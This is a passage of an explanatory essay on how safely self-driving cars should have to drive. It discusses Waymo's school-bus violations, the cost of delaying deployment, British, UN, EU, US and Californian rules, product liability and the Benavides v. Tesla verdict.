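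People may also react strongly because they feel betrayed. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Koehler and Gershoff (2003), whose participants chose a vaccine that failed to protect 2% of people over one that failed to protect 1% but directly harmed 0.01%. For every 10,000 people vaccinated, they accepted leaving 100 more unprotected to avoid directly harming one. Koehler and Gershoff also found that people awarded larger punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. Such feelings help to explain anger at a car that its maker advertised as safe, but they don't justify keeping the more dangerous option.

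### Profit, and nobody at the wheel

Dave Cortese, a California state senator, told Baron that Waymo was taking "a tremendous risk" by trying to grow as fast as possible. His complaint rests on the view that a company shouldn't endanger people on the street for its own profit. But an injury is no worse because someone made money from the trip, and taxi and haulage firms already impose risks for profit, as private drivers do for convenience.

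The stronger version of the objection is about who bears the risk. If robotaxis replace more dangerous drivers, pedestrians gain even if they never buy a ride. But a child getting off a school bus could face more danger while everyone else faces less. That would justify a separate limit on errors around school buses, so that the company can't offset harm to children with fewer crashes at junctions. Profit also gives a company a reason to describe its record favourably, which is a better argument for independent access to the data than for any particular crash rate.

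The last reason is that there may be nobody to hold responsible, though people do look for someone. *Not in Control, but Liable?* reports seven experiments with 2,668 people. Participants held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible for injuring a pedestrian than passengers in an ordinary taxi, though neither had any control. Participants also expected the occupants to foresee what might happen if they used such a car. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 participants put little blame on users of fully autonomous cars and much of it on manufacturers and the government. The two results are compatible, since an occupant can get little blame and still get more than a taxi passenger.

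Awad and Levine leave open what participants mean when they blame a car. Participants may want the company punished, or they may mean only that the car caused the death, as when people blame a forest fire for destroying homes.

The absence of a human driver can justify judging a machine's errors more strictly if it also removes the incentive to be careful. A person who illegally passes a school bus risks a fine, a criminal charge and a lifetime of guilt. These don't deter software, so the pressure has to fall on the company. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* argues that a company confident in its system should be willing to accept liability for it, and says Waymo does so while Tesla does not. Where a company pays for the harm and a regulator can stop its fleet, the lack of a driver is a weaker reason to demand extra safety. But payment does little to address a risk that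 could kill a child, so testing beforehand still matters.

### The lives that delay may cost

A strict safety standard leads to more deaths if it keeps self-driving cars off the road when they are already safer than the people they would replace. Kalra and Groves (2017), in a RAND report that Shariff and colleagues summarise, compared policies that would allow self-driving cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average driver. Over 30 years, allowing them at 10% would save hundreds of thousands more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. The cars would start saving lives earlier, and driving on real roads would help developers improve them sooner.

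About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018. Suppose self-driving cars did 20% of the driving. They would save about 740 lives a year if they were 10% safer than human drivers, and about 6,660 if they were 90% safer.

Now suppose that an early release reaches 90% after ten years, while a developer who waits takes 15. By year 15, the early release has saved 7,400 lives in its first ten years (even if it doesn't improve until year ten) and another 33,300 in the next five, while waiting has saved none. More than four-fifths of the difference comes from learning faster. If developers could learn as quickly from simulation and supervised driving, releasing early would save only 7,400 more lives than waiting. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much developers learn from unsupervised driving that they couldn't learn otherwise.

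Liu, Wang and Vincent reply that early release could backfire. Cars that were only slightly safer would still have many crashes, and people might react so strongly that they refused to use them. In the example, if the cars did 5% of the driving instead of 20%, they would save 185 lives a year at first. This is a serious practical objection, but Liu, Wang and Vincent take the public's strictness as given and don't show that it is right. Their evidence also comes largely from hypothetical questions, and many people have since chosen to ride in the cars.

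Nobody can confirm a 10% improvement until the cars have driven enormous distances. If cars that seem 10% safer are really 10% more dangerous, the same release would cause 740 more deaths a year. Koopman told Baron that Waymo could credibly claim to be on course to beat human drivers but hadn't driven enough to make that claim about deaths. The case for an early release is stronger when the measured advantage is much larger than 10%, as it is for Waymo's injury crashes.

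Mawakana's position fits this argument, provided companies are transparent, which is her own condition. The public still doesn't know in what share of encounters Waymo's cars pass a stopped school bus. Baron also quotes her calling the Atlanta bus incident an "edge case", although Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. Sumwalt wants the technology implemented properly before it is widely used, but he doesn't specify what failure rate or evidence would meet his "higher standard".

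A city can usually respond to a fault without banning the cars. Austin's school district asked Waymo only to stop driving at school hours. Even that could have led to deaths. If it had moved 100,000 miles a month from Waymo's cars to human drivers, there would have been about 0.02 more serious-injury crashes a month, based on Waymo's figures. Waymo's cars were committing about 6.5 school-bus violations a month in Austin, so stopping them would have prevented more serious injuries than it caused only if more than about one violation in 300 seriously injured a child. Nobody knows the real proportion, and some of the human drivers would have passed school buses too. Putting safety drivers in the cars at those hours, as Koopman suggested, would have avoided the trade-off.

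## The standard that regulators and courts apply

A robotaxi drives past a school bus with its stop arm out and hits no one. That breaks American traffic law, but whether the car has also failed a safety test depends on the test:

| Test | What it measures | Result for this robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Safer than the average driver | crashes per mile | passes, because it didn't crash |
| Positive risk balance | total harm on the roads, with and without such cars | probably passes |
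| As good as a careful and competent driver | what such a driver would have done | fails on this occasion |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | how likely and severe the harm is, and often how easily the developer could reduce it | depends mainly on how often it happens |
| Obedience to traffic law | the traffic code | fails |

The first two tests can disagree. In 2017, a German government ethics commission argued that a state should license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving, which the commission called a "positive balance of risks." Suppose robotaxis crash 20% less per mile than human drivers, but cheap rides attract passengers from trains, so 130 million robotaxi miles replace 100 million human ones. Total harm rises by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04) even though each mile is safer. Both tests measure harm, so a violation that injures nobody barely affects either result.

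The careful-driver standard is easy to apply to a single manoeuvre but hard to apply to a fleet. Careful people occasionally miss a stop arm too, and none of the main rules specifies how many lapses per 10,000 encounters it takes before a driver no longer counts as careful. The unreasonable-risk standard is similarly open to interpretation. One unexplained pass in a million encounters might be tolerable, but one a week with a known cause would not be.

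Traffic law provides the clearest standard for judging driving errors, but it differs between countries. Under the Highway Code, British drivers don't have to stop for a school bus but should pass it slowly and carefully, so the same manoeuvre could be an offence in Austin and acceptable in Leeds.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines two of the tests. Its section 2, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to write principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. A vehicle must also be able to travel legally, which the Act defines as having an acceptably low risk of committing traffic infractions, so a single infraction doesn't disqualify it.

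The principles are still a draft. The government's consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes ten principles and a minimum standard equal to that of a careful and competent driver. The consultation ran until 9 September 2026, and the final version should go to Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026).

The first principle is to obey traffic law. The sixth may matter more for school buses, because under it developers should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", such as children getting off a bus.

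England's and Scotland's Law Commissions had earlier considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause a fault accident, and the average driver. A good reason not to use the second is that a car could pass a school bus and still meet it, as long as it hit no one. The commissions found opinion divided and left the choice to ministers. When the government later proposed the careful and competent driver as the standard, 56% of respondents agreed and 39% did not. Some of those who disagreed wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one.

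The government rejected a higher standard mainly because nobody has defined one, and because extra British requirements could delay cars that would save lives. It also rejected a numerical target because British fleets are too small to produce meaningful crash rates, police data are unreliable in some areas, and crash statistics arrive after the decision to authorise a vehicle. These objections are sound, since a fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than American drivers.

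Officials would instead judge behaviour, such as how a car anticipates hazards and interacts with other road users. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems, using as its benchmark a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. Officials can test behaviour before release, which is an advantage. The weakness is the government's assumption that a vehicle that behaves well in its assessment will produce a safe fleet. Waymo's cars passed school buses even though its approval process also covered traffic law.

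### The UN and EU rules

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It shows what happens when regulators turn a careful driver into numbers. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is longer than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. A car that responds after 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared covers 0.35v + v²/12 metres relative to the other vehicle before the speeds match. Dividing by v gives the formula. (The rule applies only if the other vehicle holds its speed and its sideways movement was visible for long enough beforehand.)

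At a speed difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The regulation's model of a careful human takes 1.15 seconds to perceive the risk and start braking, so that driver would need almost 20 metres when braking equally hard. On this point, the regulation requires more than careful human driving. It covers only roads that exclude pedestrians, so it provides no useful standard for driving around school buses.

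The broader UN rules cover automated driving systems in general. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and Britain all backed them in June 2026. One version, Regulation 185, will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object within six months of the formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). A parallel version, Global Technical Regulation 26, binds companies only once a country writes it into its own law, as Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains for Canada.

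Both versions require a system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, show that its simulators are credible, and monitor its cars after release (UN News, 2026). According to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on these processes than on pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits learned systems, which can pass any fixed set of tests and still fail elsewhere, but it makes the outcome depend on how thoroughly an auditor questions the manufacturer.

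The phrase "competent and careful" is itself open to interpretation. In May 2026, Britain proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies the phrase. Under the proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), manufacturers could use either a model driver, as in Regulation 157, or a list of behaviours. Two companies could therefore meet the same standard in different ways, and their results might not be comparable.

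Bennett Jones adds that a system may not rely on real-time learning. Companies can still retrain a network and release the result, but a car may not adjust its own weights on the road. Without this ban, a developer could not say which version had passed the tests.

In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs approval of fully automated vehicles, and its current version dates from 24 March 2026. The original text also uses absence of unreasonable risk as its standard, and gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as an example of an acceptable level. At an average of 30 mph, that is 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles, less than a third of the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Like any limit on crash rates, it doesn't restrict violations that hurt nobody.

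### American defect and recall law

No federal agency approves an automated driver before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and airbags, and NHTSA acts if a defect appears later. Federal law defines motor vehicle safety as protection against unreasonable risk of accidents, and of death or injury in an accident, so NHTSA can act before a crash happens. Once a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must report the defect within five working days.

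A single failure seldom proves a defect. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a case about truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that the government can prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures in normal use. The number that counts as significant depends partly on how dangerous the failure is. A dozen citations that the company itself traces to one fault, as in Waymo's school bus recall, are much harder to dismiss as chance than one unexplained pass of a school bus.

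### California's rules of April 2026

California requires companies to get permission before they deploy autonomous vehicles. Under the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company must submit a safety case and certify that its system is designed to obey traffic law, "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of people in the car or around it. That exception would cover running a red light to escape an out-of-control truck, but not passing a stopped school bus to save time.

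The department then decides whether the system poses an unreasonable risk. The old wording required the department to be satisfied that the vehicles were "safe to operate on public roads". The new wording is more realistic, since no vehicle is perfectly safe, but it leaves the department to decide which risks are unreasonable.

The larger change is in enforcement. Until 2026, the department could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). When cars from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, blocked emergency crews in August 2023, officials wanted a milder measure and had to negotiate a voluntary halving of the fleet. They can now limit how many cars a company runs, or where, when and in what weather they drive, or require a person in the car. If officials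 find an imminent hazard, the limit applies immediately, as it did when they took Waymo off the freeways in November. The department could also order the school bus restrictions that Austin's school district could only request.

Since 1 July 2026, police can also issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes this as allowing police to "cite" companies, but the section on notices sets no fine. According to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicles Noncompliance* (2026), a company that fails to pass on a notice may have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked.

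The notices could also help outsiders find out whether a repair has worked. After a notice, the department can ask the company to identify every incident of the same type and the software version in each car. The public record of Waymo's school bus violations lacks these details.

### Proving that an update did no harm

The rules differ in what a developer must show before installing a retrained release:

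| Rule | Requirement for a software change |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | assess whether the update affects the approved system; report relevant changes to the approval authority, which may require new tests |
| UN Regulation 185, once in force | keep the safety case and safety management sound; type-approval procedures should apply to changes |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | report changes that affect the approval; the authority may require new tests |
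| British Act | not settled; conditions on each authorisation can cover updates |
| American federal law | no approval; recall the cars if a safety defect appears |
| California | no new application unless the change is on a fixed list |

In California, the changes that require a new application include driving on new roads, in new areas or at different hours, using a new vehicle model, and removing a stated restriction. For most cars, such a change also requires an updated safety case and 25,000 more test miles. Retraining is not on the list, so Waymo could replace every weight in its network without a new application, but it would need one to run the same software for an extra hour each night.

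Type approval, the European system of official checks before sale, comes closest to requiring proof. But it mainly checks whether the new release still meets the requirements, and a release can meet them all and drive worse than its predecessor. None of these systems clearly requires a case-by-case comparison, which would expose negative flips, the scenarios that the old release passed and the new one fails. A regulator could require the developer to list these scenarios and justify each serious case, without setting a pass mark.

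### One act or a whole design

Regulators can act on a near miss, but a claim for damages usually requires an injury. Suppose a car passes the bus and hits a child.

If a person was driving, the family can sue for negligence. They must show that the driver owed the child a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable driver would have done, and so caused the injury. The driver cannot defend the claim by pointing to thirty years of careful driving. In many American states, breaking a safety law such as the school bus rule is enough to prove that the driver fell short.

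If software was driving, the family will often rely on product liability, which concerns the product's design. They commonly have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. One wrong decision doesn't prove the design was bad, so they may need experts, internal test results and records of similar failures.

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, an alternative design doesn't count if it would have introduced other dangers of equal or greater size. A developer could therefore argue in its defence that the available repair would have made the car stop for school buses but fail at pedestrian crossings. That argument may be fair if regression tests support it, but if the company never ran the comparison, the plaintiffs can use that against it.

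Courts sometimes describe reasonable care as a comparison of costs. A precaution is due if

B < P × L

where B is its cost, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the harm. Take the earlier example of 72 illegal passes in a school year, with one in 1,000 injuring a child, and value the injury at $10 million. The expected harm is 72 × 0.001 × $10 million, or $720,000 a year. On these invented figures, a repair costing $500,000 a year would be due and one costing $2 million would not. A human driver has no such argument about a stop arm, because legislators have already decided that everyone must wait.

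The two kinds of claim can overlap. In Austin, a human remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that a bus had no active signals. If the car had then injured a child, the family could have alleged ordinary negligence by the assistant and held the employer responsible, without challenging the network's design.

### Widen and Koopman's computer driver

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Phil Koopman want to make the first kind of claim available against software. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they propose that the law recognise a "computer driver" with the same duty of care as a human one. The manufacturer would pay if the car did something that would be negligent in a person. A court would compare the driving with that of a reasonable human, without needing to find the fault in the software's weights.

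The change would make a large difference for the injured child. Video of the extended stop arm might be enough to establish fault, as it would if a human had been driving, and the company's average crash rate would be irrelevant.

One objection is that the proposal punishes a company whose cars are safer overall. A company whose fleet caused 80% fewer injuries would still pay damages for each injury caused by negligence. But good human drivers also pay damages for their mistakes, and a company with fewer crashes would have fewer claims to settle. The proposal also wouldn't by itself keep safer cars out of service, since a company can pay damages and continue operating.

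A better objection is that a standard of human care is poorly suited to judging a machine. A reasonable person cannot see in every direction at once or react in a third of a second, so under that standard there might be no liability for a crash that the car's sensors and brakes should have prevented. Those cases would still need product liability. Jurors will also have no human example for odd errors, such as braking for a shadow, although they can still ask whether a careful driver would have braked.

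Others would compensate victims without first establishing who was at fault. Britain partly did this in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. When a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer generally pays the victim first and can then claim against whoever was responsible. This is quicker for the family than proving negligence, but it does less to establish publicly whether the driving was bad. Neither this scheme nor a negligence claim deals with a pass that injures nobody.

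### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The best-known American verdict concerns driver assistance, where the driver is still supposed to watch the road. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

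McGee's inattention was an ordinary lapse. The case against Tesla was about the product, including whether its design and warnings let drivers rely on Autopilot where they shouldn't. In August 2025, jurors found Tesla 33% responsible. Michigan Public (2025) puts total compensation at $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports another $200 million in punitive damages.

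Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending there. The Chamber argues that the verdict would create a duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. This argument is serious if Tesla's design was normal for its time, but a whole industry can adopt too little protection.

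The punitive award looks more vulnerable. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) says the award has no legal basis because jurors held the driver primarily responsible and Tesla did nothing reprehensible. The first reason is weak, since a party with a minority share of the blame can still have acted reprehensibly. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, three state attorneys general want the judgment thrown out, or at least the punitive part cut to three times compensatory damages. Three times Tesla's share of those damages would be about $128 million.

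Tesla separately argues that a pretrial agreement limits it to three times its own share, for a total of $172 million. The plaintiffs say the multiple applies to all the compensation, which would leave the full award in place.

The verdict doesn't settle how courts will treat a driverless taxi. Jurors could assign two-thirds of the blame to McGee, who was driving, but a Waymo car has no driver to share the blame. A case about a repeated failure that the company already knew of would also differ from one in which a driver reached for his phone.

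### Where machines and people face different law

The stated standard is often the same for automated and human drivers. "Careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human driving in Britain, according to *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, and American traffic codes apply to both kinds of driver. Widen and Koopman propose treating the two equally in claims for damages as well.

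The law is stricter with automated cars than with human drivers, both before they drive and after they fail. A person takes a short test and needs no safety case, and in California only automated cars must store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision. When a robotaxi illegally passes a school bus, regulators can demand data about every similar event and limit the whole fleet, whereas a person's violation doesn't lead to restrictions on other drivers with the same habits. The difference is reasonable because all the cars share the fault and one company can correct it.

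For a single violation, though, the penalty may be lighter for a robotaxi company than for a human driver. A Californian who illegally passes a school bus risks a fine and points on their licence, while a robotaxi company receives a notice that carries neither. The violation may have no further consequence unless officials find a pattern.

Human drivers who illegally pass a bus mostly go unpunished because police can't watch every bus and the drivers leave no log for a regulator to request. When the Waymo car passed the bus on East Oltorf Street, five human drivers passed it too. Cameras on the bus could lead to fines for those drivers, but only Waymo had to explain to a federal agency how it would prevent further violations.
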